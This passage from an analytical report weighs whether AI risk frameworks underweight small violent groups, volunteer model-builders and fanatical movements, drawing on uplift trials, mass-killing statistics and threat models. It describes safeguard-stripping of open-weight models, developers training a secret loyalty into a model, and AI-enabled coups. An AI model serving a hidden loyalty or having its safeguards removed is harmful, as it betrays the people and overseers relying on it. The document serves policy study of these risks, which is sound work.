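The first pathway is capability transfer, in which fighters bring skills out of a war zone or states pass them to armed groups they sponsor. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have also reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. But the growth in attacks came before those reports, so the training can't explain it. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this, and also acknowledge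 that human skill, not AI, has spread so far.

In AI-assisted planning, a chatbot replaces a mentor, so more people can attempt an attack and their plans improve. They still have to obtain materials, build something that works and use it without being caught, which is why decades of freely available bomb manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks. AI agents that can run laboratory equipment or break into computer networks might eventually remove some of these obstacles.

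In the remaining pathway, AI helps separate groups coordinate. Armed groups that share no ideology already make one-off exchanges when both sides benefit. AI might help them find partners and synchronise attacks, or let a state build a network of allied militias in far less than the four decades it took Iran.

The table shows how likely Kempkey and colleagues think it is that each factor will rise, in the near term and as AI advances.

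| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability transfer | Unlikely in both periods | Likely or probable, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility, then likely or probable | Realistic possibility, then likely or probable | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
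| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

These terms come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines "unlikely" as a probability of roughly 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" as 40 to just under 50, "likely or probable" as 55 to 75, and "highly likely" as 80 to 90. A separate confidence rating reflects how sound the basis for the judgement is. Kempkey and colleagues give moderate confidence where documented cases support a projection, and low confidence where they have only a plausible mechanism.

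A rating of "highly likely" means that the success rate will very probably rise, but the rise could be tiny, so multiplying the entries in a row does not give an amount of harm. Kempkey and colleagues also warn that the spread of AI drives several of their pathways, including some of those to great-power war, so adding the pathways together could count that spread more than once.

Severity never gets a rating above "realistic possibility". Brobst's pairs of attacks, by contrast, are entirely about severity. In his comparison, the Oklahoma City bombing killed about 34 times as many people as the Boston bombing. The two arguments are compatible, because a conventional attack can become much deadlier without becoming catastrophic, but evidence for one gives little support to the other.

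The coordination pathway comes closest to the premise that cross-border organisation adds something, but it has the least evidence. Capability transfer has better support and depends on people who cross borders, though those people are fighters and cartel operatives. The paper gives no reason to worry about diaspora associations or congregations.

All of this depends on smaller states and non-state groups first getting access to AI capable enough to matter. Kempkey and colleagues don't predict when that will happen, and say that if AI spreads more slowly than they assume, the effects will come later or be weaker. The four-month lag suggests that these groups are already close to being able to download such AI. But as Tse and colleagues pointed out, using the largest open models takes hardware and expertise that few small groups have.

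They conclude that more small wars would probably (55 to 75 percent) increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They acknowledge that they can't say whether this risk is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power conflict, because they didn't estimate the latter. They make a good argument that analysts shouldn't assume a large gap, but they don't show that small wars get too little attention.

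### All harm or only catastrophe

Some invented numbers show why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a framework underweights a group. Suppose that people acting alone attempt 50 attacks in a year, that each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 100 people:

50 × 0.02 × 100 = 100 expected deaths.

Then a network forms, and its training and encouragement double both the number of attempts and the chance of success:

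100 × 0.04 × 100 = 400 expected deaths.

Meanwhile a well-funded team makes a single attempt, with a 1 percent chance of success, to release a pathogen that would kill a million people:

1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths.

A framework that covers only attacks that would kill at least a thousand people, roughly OpenAI's threshold, excludes the network. By the framework's own standard this is correct, because none of the network's attacks comes close to a thousand deaths. A framework that covers all harm should count the network's 400 expected deaths, and it underweights the network if it allocates nothing to conventional attacks. But those deaths are a little under 4 percent of the 10,400 expected in total, so someone who cares only about expected deaths could agree with Brobst and still spend nearly the whole budget on biology.

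That result depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent chance that the pathogen succeeds. If the real chance is 0.04 percent, the two threats are equal. If it is 0.01 percent, the network accounts for 80 percent of the total.

The public would also see the two threats very differently, because 100 attempts at 4 percent each give the network about a 98 percent chance of at least one successful attack, while there is a 99 percent chance that the pathogen kills nobody. A government that has to answer for attacks that happen therefore has a reason to give the network more than 4 percent of its attention, and the expected-harm formula leaves this reason out.

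Even a framework that covers only catastrophes could be wrong to ignore the network. Suppose someone in the network has laboratory experience and helps the well-funded team, raising its chance of success from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. That adds 1,000 expected deaths, more than three times the 300 that the network added through conventional attacks. Kempkey and colleagues are concerned with this kind of effect, since they write about catastrophic terrorism and treat the ordinary death toll of small wars as well understood. Brobst and Fishman are mostly concerned with conventional attacks. Someone who thinks labs should deal only with catastrophes can therefore disregard much of what Brobst and Fishman recommend, but still has to respond to Kempkey and colleagues' argument.

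Fishman thinks terrorists might choose diseases of livestock or crops, which are easier to handle and would disrupt a country without killing many people. A framework that measures catastrophe only in deaths would miss such an attack, but one that also counts economic damage, as OpenAI's does, might cover it if the losses were large enough.

### Volunteers who build AI

The remaining version of the complaint concerns collectives with no violent intent that fine-tune and publish models, mostly for good reasons. They may escape attention because rule-writers focus on companies. A volunteer project normally has no safety team or framework of its own, and its training runs use millions of times less compute than the EU's threshold.

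Fishman comes close to this argument. He observes that open models get less scrutiny than those of the large labs, even though they are good enough for many harmful purposes. He also observes that companies that host open models have less mature safeguards. He wants researchers to include open models when comparing the risks of different systems, and he wants hosts to build teams that look for patterns of abuse. He concedes that these measures won't stop anyone from running a model on their own machine.

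Tech Against Terrorism adds that free tools can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that models altered this way complied with nearly every request in its tests. It opposes banning open models and recommends intervening where people distribute and evaluate them.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result may have no violent aim. The expected-harm formula assigns that person zero harm because they make no attempts, but they may raise the success rate of strangers who do. If a published model raised the success rate of the 50 lone attackers in the invented example from 2 to 3 percent, it would add 50 expected deaths. A threat model that starts with a list of people who want to do harm will miss this unless it also includes suppliers.

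The remedy also has to differ. Fishman proposes that Congress treat deliberately fine-tuning a model to facilitate violence as evidence of premeditation, without increasing the liability of the underlying models' developers. That would not affect a volunteer without that purpose, but advice, free test suites and checks by hosting sites might. These measures would burden peaceful projects less than rules written for companies with legal departments.

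## The view that states and companies deserve most of the attention

An analyst can accept everything Fishman and Brobst report about small groups and still want AI risk frameworks to focus on governments and large companies. On this view, the worst outcomes will come from the most capable AI systems, which very few organisations can afford to build or run in large numbers.

### The cost of computing power

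Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, Elon Musk's Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. A rough calculation shows how far that is beyond a group of volunteers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. To reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a single chip would need

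10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 790 years. A collective with 100 chips would need about eight years. If Colossus 2 contained only H100s, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts with its supporting equipment, it would hold roughly 675,000 of them and finish in about ten hours. Volunteers can pool their chips over the internet, but they would need thousands to train anything close to a leading model.

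A group that downloads an open-weight model avoids nearly all of this cost, and the best open models are only about four months behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason why chips would still matter. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the training-data company Scale AI. They expect large numbers of AI agents to work much like a skilled workforce, so a country's power will depend on how many agents it can run as well as how capable each one is. If they are right, a movement running ten copies of an excellent model has something like ten excellent employees, while a large company has hundreds of thousands.

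This reasoning applies well to economic output and military strength, which grow with the amount of work done, but less well to biological weapons. Ten excellent employees may be enough to design a pathogen, and a rival with a hundred thousand employees can't easily undo its release.

### Seizing power with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about what the owners of the most capable systems could do to everyone else. They imagine a state using AI to locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, which would leave its rivals unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Such a state could dictate terms to the world, and AI surveillance might make its government impossible to overthrow from within.

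The people who control an AI system could also turn it on their own country. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, discussed this risk in an interview (Wiblin, 2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and workers to keep the economy running, and both can refuse. Davidson worries that AI systems could do these jobs, so that a tiny group would no longer need anyone else's consent.

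He describes three ways this might happen. Plotters could subvert an existing army that relies on AI, an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled armed force. The first two are mostly open to people who already hold office or command. A movement could in principle build its own force, but it would need factories, money and a great deal of computing power, so a large company is much more likely to do it.

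Developers could also train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everyone. An army that later adopted the model might not notice. Whoever did this would probably work at the company that trained the model, but they might do it for a cause as readily as for their employer.

No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Even someone who thinks such a coup unlikely may consider it a more serious threat than a series of bombings, because a government that no one can remove could do harm for generations.

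### Protecting against everyone downstream

A rule that binds a dozen companies is much easier to enforce than one that binds every forum, church and campaign that might use their models. It can also protect against all of these groups at once, because a model that refuses to help design a pathogen refuses a lone student and an organised cell alike.

Hendrycks and colleagues include this idea in a plan that is otherwise mostly about states. They want governments to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, to strengthen their own economies and armies, and to keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its AI project by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by striking its data centres.

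A terrorist group usually has no data centre to strike, and threats may not deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on deterrence to limit superpowers' intentions and propose nonproliferation to limit terrorists' capabilities. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track nuclear weapons materials, by monitoring shipments and having manufacturers build location checks into the chips. AI companies would protect their model weights from theft. They would also detect and block malicious use, as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens.

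All of these duties fall on governments, chip suppliers and AI companies, and none on the groups themselves. The plan still treats terrorist groups as a prominent danger, which counts against the complaint that state-centred thinkers forget about non-state violence. But its definition of a rogue actor is very broad. It covers both North Korea, which has a national budget and professional hackers, and movements of a few hundred people, which have neither. The two would need quite different safeguards.

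The protection also weakens once a capable model's weights are public, because users can then remove the safeguards. Chip tracking would still hinder a group that wanted to run the largest models, but not a group adapting a smaller one. The diocese that fine-tuned a model on its catechism, for example, would need a single H100 for about an hour and a quarter. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight AI increases the risk. Their comparison with uranium works for chips, which are scarce and hard to make, but it fits model weights badly because anyone can copy them for almost nothing.

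Measures against coups can also conflict with measures against terrorists. The Forethought researchers recommend sharing access to powerful AI more widely, so that no small group has a monopoly on it, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict access. A government could satisfy both by giving legislators, courts and competing companies supervised access to the same systems. If a company published the weights, it would weaken its own monopoly but also give access to the groups that nonproliferation is meant to exclude.

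### Deaths from mass violence since 1800

The historical record also favours the state-centred view. Some of the clearest figures come from a paper with a different emphasis, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, in which Althaus and colleagues argue that analysts should pay more attention to fanatical belief and less to types of government. They define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into good and evil camps, and will use any means to win, including mass violence. Strong conviction alone doesn't qualify. Martin Luther King held radical views for his time, but he remained open to evidence and rejected violence.

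They compiled 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each and 266 million in total. They then sorted the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the total, by who did the killing. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other three rows.

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
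| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | Under 8 million | Under 3% |
| Non-governmental actors | About 17 million | About 7% |

Althaus and colleagues attribute 174 million of the deaths, or 69 percent, to fanatics, but totalitarian regimes were responsible for 138 million of those. Even if fanatics caused every non-governmental death in the table, those deaths would be only about a tenth of the 174 million.

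The cut-off of 500,000 deaths leaves out practically all terrorism, which seems unfair when the question is about small groups, but including it would hardly change the result. Ten thousand deaths a year for a century would add up to one million, or 0.4 percent of the total.

Counting only intentional deaths has a larger effect on the non-governmental share. Althaus and colleagues exclude the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, because they judge that neither government set out to starve people. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. Including all of these famines would have lowered the non-governmental share to between 5 and 6 percent.

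They also leave out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. Private merchants and chartered companies ran much of the Atlantic trade. The killing in the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, another of the ten worst episodes, was primarily for profit, and Leopold held the territory as his personal property. Both cases are evidence for watching commercial organisations as well as governments, though the businesses in both relied on a state's protection.

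The non-governmental share depends heavily on how one war is classified. The Taiping Rebellion, in which followers of a self-proclaimed messiah tried to overthrow China's Qing dynasty, killed over 20 million people, about as many as the total in the bottom row of the table. Moving it to another row would either roughly double the non-governmental figure or nearly eliminate it, depending on which row it is in now. The death toll is uncertain because records from the time are poor. Althaus and colleagues estimate that only about half of the deaths came directly from violence.

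Other scholars have the same difficulty with classification. R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist, collected figures on killings by governments, but Harff, who reviewed his work, notes that he counted rebels and warlords as "de facto governments". By Rummel's figures, governments killed about six civilians for every soldier who died in war in the twentieth century, but some of those civilians were killed by people whom others would call non-state actors. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, puts deaths in mass killings since 1900 at between 80 million and 200 million. Althaus and colleagues describe their classifications as uncertain and point out that they are not historians.

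These uncertainties could plausibly move the non-governmental share to 3 or 15 percent, but they seem unlikely to bring it near the share of states. The figures show who could kill on a huge scale in the past, which is weaker evidence about who will be able to in future.

### Movements that became regimes

Althaus and colleagues reply that dangerous regimes often began as movements. If ideology creates the regime, analysts who wait for the regime to appear start too late. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, about eight years before he took office, and the Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before the Bolsheviks seized power.

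The movements did come first, but the mass killing came after they had taken control of a state. Before 1933 the Nazis had street fighters who beat and murdered opponents. To kill millions they needed an army, a police force, railways and a civil service that would keep lists of names.

The examples are also all movements that succeeded. Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to one billion people alive today, 6 to 12 percent of humanity, hold fanatical views. They base this mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence, and they warn that answering a survey is different from acting and that the estimate depends on where one draws the line. If it is even roughly right, fanatical belief is far too common to predict mass killing, and nearly everyone who holds such beliefs never takes part in any. Fanatical control of a government is much rarer. Althaus and colleagues find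 only three authoritarian states clearly in this position (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together hold about 2 percent of the world's population.

Movements seldom take over a healthy state. Althaus and colleagues estimate, in what they call a crude analysis, that more than 70 percent of the major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. Governments might therefore do more to keep fanatics out of power by avoiding such wars than by watching movements closely.

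A movement can also build a state instead of capturing one. Kikuchi's *The Intolerant Ideology of the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom* dates the Taiping movement to 1850–1864, and for most of that time it governed from Nanjing, with its own army and officials. ISIS also built a state after 2014, on a smaller scale, with tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of perhaps $2 billion. Both groups needed territory and revenue before they could kill as many people as they did, which supports the emphasis on states. But analysts who considered only established governments would have noticed either group late.

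### Whether AI removes the need for a state

Althaus and colleagues also reply that the past may be a poor guide, because technology could "decouple capacity for harm from state control". A single fanatic or a small group might control a superintelligent AI that did whatever they wanted, and could then do harm that has until now required a government.

That would be very dangerous, but the argument from computing power suggests that the small group would probably sit inside a leading company or government. Althaus and colleagues see almost no chance that the most fanatical regimes could catch up with the leading AI companies. A movement with less money than North Korea would presumably find it even harder. On this point their argument reaches the same conclusion as Davidson's, that the people best placed to misuse such a system are those who already have it.

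An outside movement would need help from an insider. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and committed communist, passed designs for the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's strict security. He acted out of ideology, but only a state could turn the designs into a weapon. Stolen model weights take much less work to use, so someone like Fuchs today could help a much smaller organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues list preventing "ideological leaks" among the difficult problems of information security.

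A small group's prospects also depend on whether it wants to rule people or kill them. Ruling millions of people takes surveillance, human or machine police, and the computing power to run it all, which favours states and large companies, while killing them might take only a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to cause a global pandemic and failed, and most terrorist groups have been cautious about unfamiliar weapons. AI could supply skill that such a cult lacked, so biological weapons are the most plausible way for a group to gain the capacity for great harm without controlling a state. Company frameworks already concentrate on that danger.

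Althaus and colleagues' own recommendations mostly apply to governments and AI companies. They favour controls on computing power, better protection of model weights, safeguards against coups, and training that makes AI systems less prone to fanaticism. They think tackling the causes of fanaticism through economic support or psychotherapy is too difficult with present means. An AI company could adopt the measures recommended for it without knowing which movement, if any, its users belonged to.

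## The view that frameworks should assess capabilities and leave identity aside

A framework can cover both states and small groups. If a model can guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon, it is dangerous whether the beginner is a soldier, a cult member or a student with a grudge. A developer could therefore measure what the model lets people do and block the dangerous help for everyone, without listing the groups it fears. Most company frameworks already come close to this, since they describe attackers by skill and money.

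### The case for ignoring who is asking

An AI company usually knows very little about its users. It may have an email address and a payment card, but an attacker can falsely claim to be a nurse. Once the company publishes a model's weights, it doesn't know how many users the model has. Lists of dangerous groups don't help much, because some violent groups aren't on any government's list, as Saltman and Gilmour noted, and a new group won't be either.

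A list of enemies also leaves out people who mean no harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, warns that AI may bring more hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers into work with dangerous biological materials. Their intentions are benign or ambiguous, but they could still cause an accident. Controls that ignore identity, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders, apply to them as much as to a terrorist.

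Refusing a type of request from everyone works best when almost nobody has a good reason to make it. Very few people need help making a nerve agent, but soldiers, museum curators and journalists all have reasons to translate a weapons manual, as did the militants in Brobst's example. Refusing all these translation requests would inconvenience many people to obstruct a few. A developer would also learn nothing from testing whether a model can translate, because every good model can.

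Companies can partly avoid this problem by limiting a risky model to verified users, as Zhang describes. Verification considers who is asking, but it can check a person's job or institution and ignore their religion and birthplace.

### What naming a community costs

A company that watched the members of one religion more closely would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a million users belong to the religion and ten of them are planning violence. A detection system that catches 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be a plotter. The same system applied to all users would have the same error rates, but the mistakes would not all fall on one community.

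Counter-terrorism policy offers some evidence of how people react. Britain's Prevent programme tries to reach people before they turn to terrorism, and since 2015 the law has required schools, universities and health services to take part. Busher, Choudhury and colleagues (2017), in *What the Prevent Duty Means for Schools and Colleges in England*, found widespread concern among staff that Muslim students might feel stigmatised, but much less support for the claim that the duty had stopped open discussion in classrooms. They asked staff, though, and students may have seen it differently.

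People who feel singled out may also stop reporting danger. Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010), in *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, interviewed Muslim Americans in New York City about whether they would help the police, including by alerting them to terrorist risks. Their answers depended mainly on whether they thought the police behaved fairly. The study measured stated willingness, which is weaker evidence than actual reports, but the result is consistent with what civil-liberties groups would expect.

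Muslim charities in the United States had a similar experience after 2001. In December of that year the government froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, then the country's largest Muslim charity. In *Blocking Faith, Freezing Charity*, the American Civil Liberties Union (2009) described Muslim donors who were afraid to give even to lawful charities. A jury convicted the foundation and five of its leaders in 2008 of supporting Hamas, but the fear also reached many donors who had nothing to do with the foundation.

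William Shawcross drew nearly the opposite lesson in his *Independent Review of Prevent* (2023), written for the British government. He noted that Islamist cases made up about 80 percent of counter-terrorism police's live investigations but only 22 percent of Prevent referrals in 2020–21, and he thought officials had become too hesitant about Islamist ideology. Several human rights groups had boycotted his review because of his past remarks about Islam. His comparison isn't conclusive, because a programme meant to reach people early may have a different caseload from the police. Still, it shows how reluctance to name an ideology could lead officials to focus on the wrong cases.

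All of this evidence concerns governments that can investigate, prosecute and close institutions. A sentence in a company's safety framework affects people much less. The stigma argument is therefore a strong objection to monitoring users by religion or national origin, but a fairly weak objection to testing whether a model will write recruitment material for violent movements. Frameworks can also name conduct, such as violent extremism, without naming the community that an extremist claims to represent.

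### Every test assumes somebody

Developers can leave religion and nationality out of a test, but they still have to decide how skilled the participants should be, how long they get and what tools they may use. A model that helps a beginner a great deal may not help a specialist at all, so a result means little unless the reader knows whom the test represents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers stop using the phrase "human uplift study" and instead state the AI system, the outcome, the population and what they compared the system with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for analysts to go beyond isolated measures of what a model can do and trace how harm would come about.

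Amazon's trial shows how many assumptions a careful test involves. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for CBRN attacks, which nobody carried out. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

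For most of the trial, participants needed at least one relevant college course but no degree in the subject. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that people with no training couldn't act on the model's advice, and that experts could already plan an attack without it. They counted an improvement as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the team retested it.

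This trial also included identity, since each participant played a character with a life history, a motive and a budget. In three of the four weapon categories, the character was a lone "incel", a man from an online subculture built around resentment over involuntary celibacy, with $7,500 to spend. The nuclear character was a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000, because the team judged that incel ideology didn't fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Everyone in a category played the same character, so the trial can't show whether the ideology affected the plans. The budget and the entry requirements probably had more effect.

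### Six attributes in place of a name

Zhang's taxonomy makes these assumptions explicit without naming any community. The attributes are:

- technical sophistication, or what people can do with an AI model, from typing prompts to changing its weights
- prior domain knowledge, or expertise in the harmful field that they have without AI
- organisational capacity, or how the people around them divide and coordinate work
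- operational infrastructure, or the equipment and access they already have
- financial capacity, or what else they could buy
- time horizon, or how long they will keep trying, including preparation

Some of the tiers rest on past cases. In one study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost under $50,000, the top of Zhang's second financial tier. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Aum, a religious group, reached the tier that Zhang otherwise associates with states and near-states, which is a good reason not to infer a group's budget from its type.

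Two invented groups illustrate the taxonomy. One is a violent cell of five people who use an ordinary chatbot, and the other is a peaceful project whose 300 volunteers fine-tune open-weight models for languages that companies neglect.

| Attribute | Violent cell | Volunteer language project |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Lowest of five tiers: types prompts | Fourth of five: changes model weights |
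| Knowledge of weapons | Second of five: knows basic concepts and can follow instructions | Lowest of five: none |
| Organisational capacity | Second of five: an informal leader, no fixed roles | No good match: many members and a public archive, but no central command |
| Infrastructure | Lowest of four: public resources | Lowest of four: home computers and rented chips |
| Money | $20,000, second of five | $20,000, second of five |
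| Time horizon | Four months, fourth of five | Several years, highest of five |

A framework that referred only to "low-resourced actors" would treat the two groups alike. The taxonomy separates them and suggests different tests. For the cell, an evaluator could give a few people with basic knowledge a chatbot and let them work together over several sessions. For the project, it would make more sense to test the model the volunteers publish, including how easily somebody else could remove its safeguards.

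Zhang's examples differ in the same way. One is a lone, radicalised researcher with graduate training. Because the researcher already has the knowledge, Zhang recommends testing that case with real specialists on planning tasks. The other is a criminal gang of five that is good with AI but knows little about its targets, so Zhang recommends testing how well a model fills those gaps.

The taxonomy doesn't cover intent. The volunteers in the table score higher than the cell on technical skill and patience, but only the cell wants to hurt anyone. Zhang's attributes help analysts estimate the success rate and severity in Kempkey and colleagues' formula, but they are almost no help in estimating its third factor, the attempt rate.

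That gap matters when an evaluator decides what to test. Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four give 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles, and no company can test more than a handful. To choose sensibly, somebody has to know which combinations exist among people who want to do harm, and that requires research on particular movements. Analysts can do this research separately and pass on only the profiles, so a company's framework need never mention a religion. This compromise seems workable, although it depends on the analysts looking at the right groups.

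### What uplift trials have measured

The results of two trials from early 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI helps novices. The larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five without it (6.6 percent).

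With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

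The other trial produced the figure of roughly fourfold accuracy that Zhang cited. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), a team led by a different Zhang, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 could program, and the team assigned each of them to work either with or without the models.

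The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is somewhat larger because it is an odds ratio. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the models alone often beat the novices using them. Nearly 90 percent of the novices with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

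The participants used much the same generation of models in both trials, so better AI can't explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that the results differ because AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That fits the results, but hands-on skill was not the only obstacle in the laboratory.

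In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to re-examine the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, participants had to choose materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the team found that only 29 ended up using a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and the team found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models might well show more uplift.

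### Testing an organised group

Neither trial included organised groups. Hong and colleagues wanted to see what a novice could learn without outside help, so they blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post in them. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of AI, but it also removed most of what an online community or a network of trusted colleagues would provide.

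RAND did test small teams in an earlier trial, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which assigned 15 cells to plan a biological attack with or without AI models. According to Gupta and colleagues, the RAND team found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result has little bearing on today's AI, and 15 cells are too few to detect anything but a large effect. The RAND team also acknowledged that the method was sensitive to the people taking part, in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*.

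AI could help a group less or more than it helps someone acting alone. A chatbot adds little if members already have a colleague who can answer their questions. But a member with some training could spot bad advice, which kept many of the novices from succeeding. The same biosecurity review suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than complete novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped, but they could check this on only one task, and almost everyone in their trial was a beginner.

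Organisation may also matter a great deal even without AI. Suppose a project has three stages, and a person has a 20 percent chance of completing each. Someone working alone has a 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, chance of finishing all three. If three different people attempt each stage and only one needs to succeed, the chance of passing a stage is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The nine people together then have about a 12 percent chance of finishing the project, more than 14 times the lone worker's chance.

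This assumes their attempts are independent, which overstates the group's chance, since members of a group tend to share the same mistakes. Each extra person might also talk. If each of the nine has a 5 percent chance of exposing the project, the group's chance of finishing undetected falls to about 7 percent, which is still about nine times the lone worker's chance.

Zhang recommends that evaluators let several people divide the work over many sessions if they want to represent organised attackers. None of the 2026 trials did this. People who want tests to ignore identity have no reason to object, because nine strangers can represent an organised group without anyone deciding what the group believes.

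### Where the three views disagree

Much of the disagreement between this view and the other two comes down to four questions:

1. Do such groups take up new technology? If violent movements mostly stay with familiar weapons, easy access to capable AI may change little, and attention to states costs little. If they adopt new tools early, frameworks have less time to adjust than the companies assume.
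2. Can they build or adapt AI without a company? If they can't, rules for the large developers are nearly enough. If they can, those rules leave a gap.
3. Do networks add more than their individual members have? If they don't, a good test on individuals already covers every movement and congregation. If they do, most current tests understate the risk from organised groups.
4. Would a different weighting change any decision? A company that named more groups but ran the same tests and kept the same safeguards would gain nothing, and the risk of stigma would be a good reason to leave the names out. The argument matters if it would lead a company to test conventional weapons, or lead a government to offer safety tools to volunteer projects.

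## How violent movements have adopted earlier technologies

Scholars of terrorism have studied for decades whether violent groups adopt new technology, and whether links between people and groups let them do more than each could alone. Most of their evidence concerns bombs, guns and aircraft, so only some of it applies to software.

### Why most groups keep to familiar weapons

Violent groups usually change weapons slowly, mainly because failure can do them so much harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of a new type of bomb that fails to explode, wasting scarce money and embarrassing the group. Mistakes can also expose members or bring retaliation. Testing the bomb first makes failure less likely but gives informers and surveillance more opportunities to find the group.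 Few members are scientists or engineers, and the old weapons work well enough. By CSIS's count, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

Terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik compared four groups in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) and found that groups mostly improve on methods they already use and rarely make radical departures. A workshop report, *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, describes innovation as a constant feature of terrorism. Both can be true, because a group can keep adjusting its methods while using the same weapon for decades. The workshop report also acknowledges that little is known about how terrorists innovate. Experiments that fail quietly rarely come to light, so groups are probably less cautious than the record suggests.

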